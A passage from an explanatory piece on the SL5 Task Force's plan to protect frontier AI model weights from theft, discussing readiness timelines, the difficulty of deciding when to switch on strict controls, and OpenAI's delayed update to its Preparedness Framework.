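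The SL5 Task Force tries to avoid the conflict by separating preparation from use. It aims for readiness within six months of a decision, so a developer would start now on buildings and chips, which take years but barely affect researchers' daily work. The developer would delay the bans on interactive coding and the tight limits on output until its models were valuable enough to justify them. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as keeping an option open, and say they considered competitive pressure and the pace of innovation, among other factors.

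The plan's weakness is the decision to switch. A thief who takes the weights in the fifth month of the switch has them for good, and a company will feel the most pressure to postpone the switch when its models are most valuable. Fixing the trigger in advance, for example at a score on a test of automated research, would help but may not be enough. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the framework's highest level. Abdullahi reports in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that in August 2026, with OpenAI's models reaching that level in cybersecurity, the next version was still to come.
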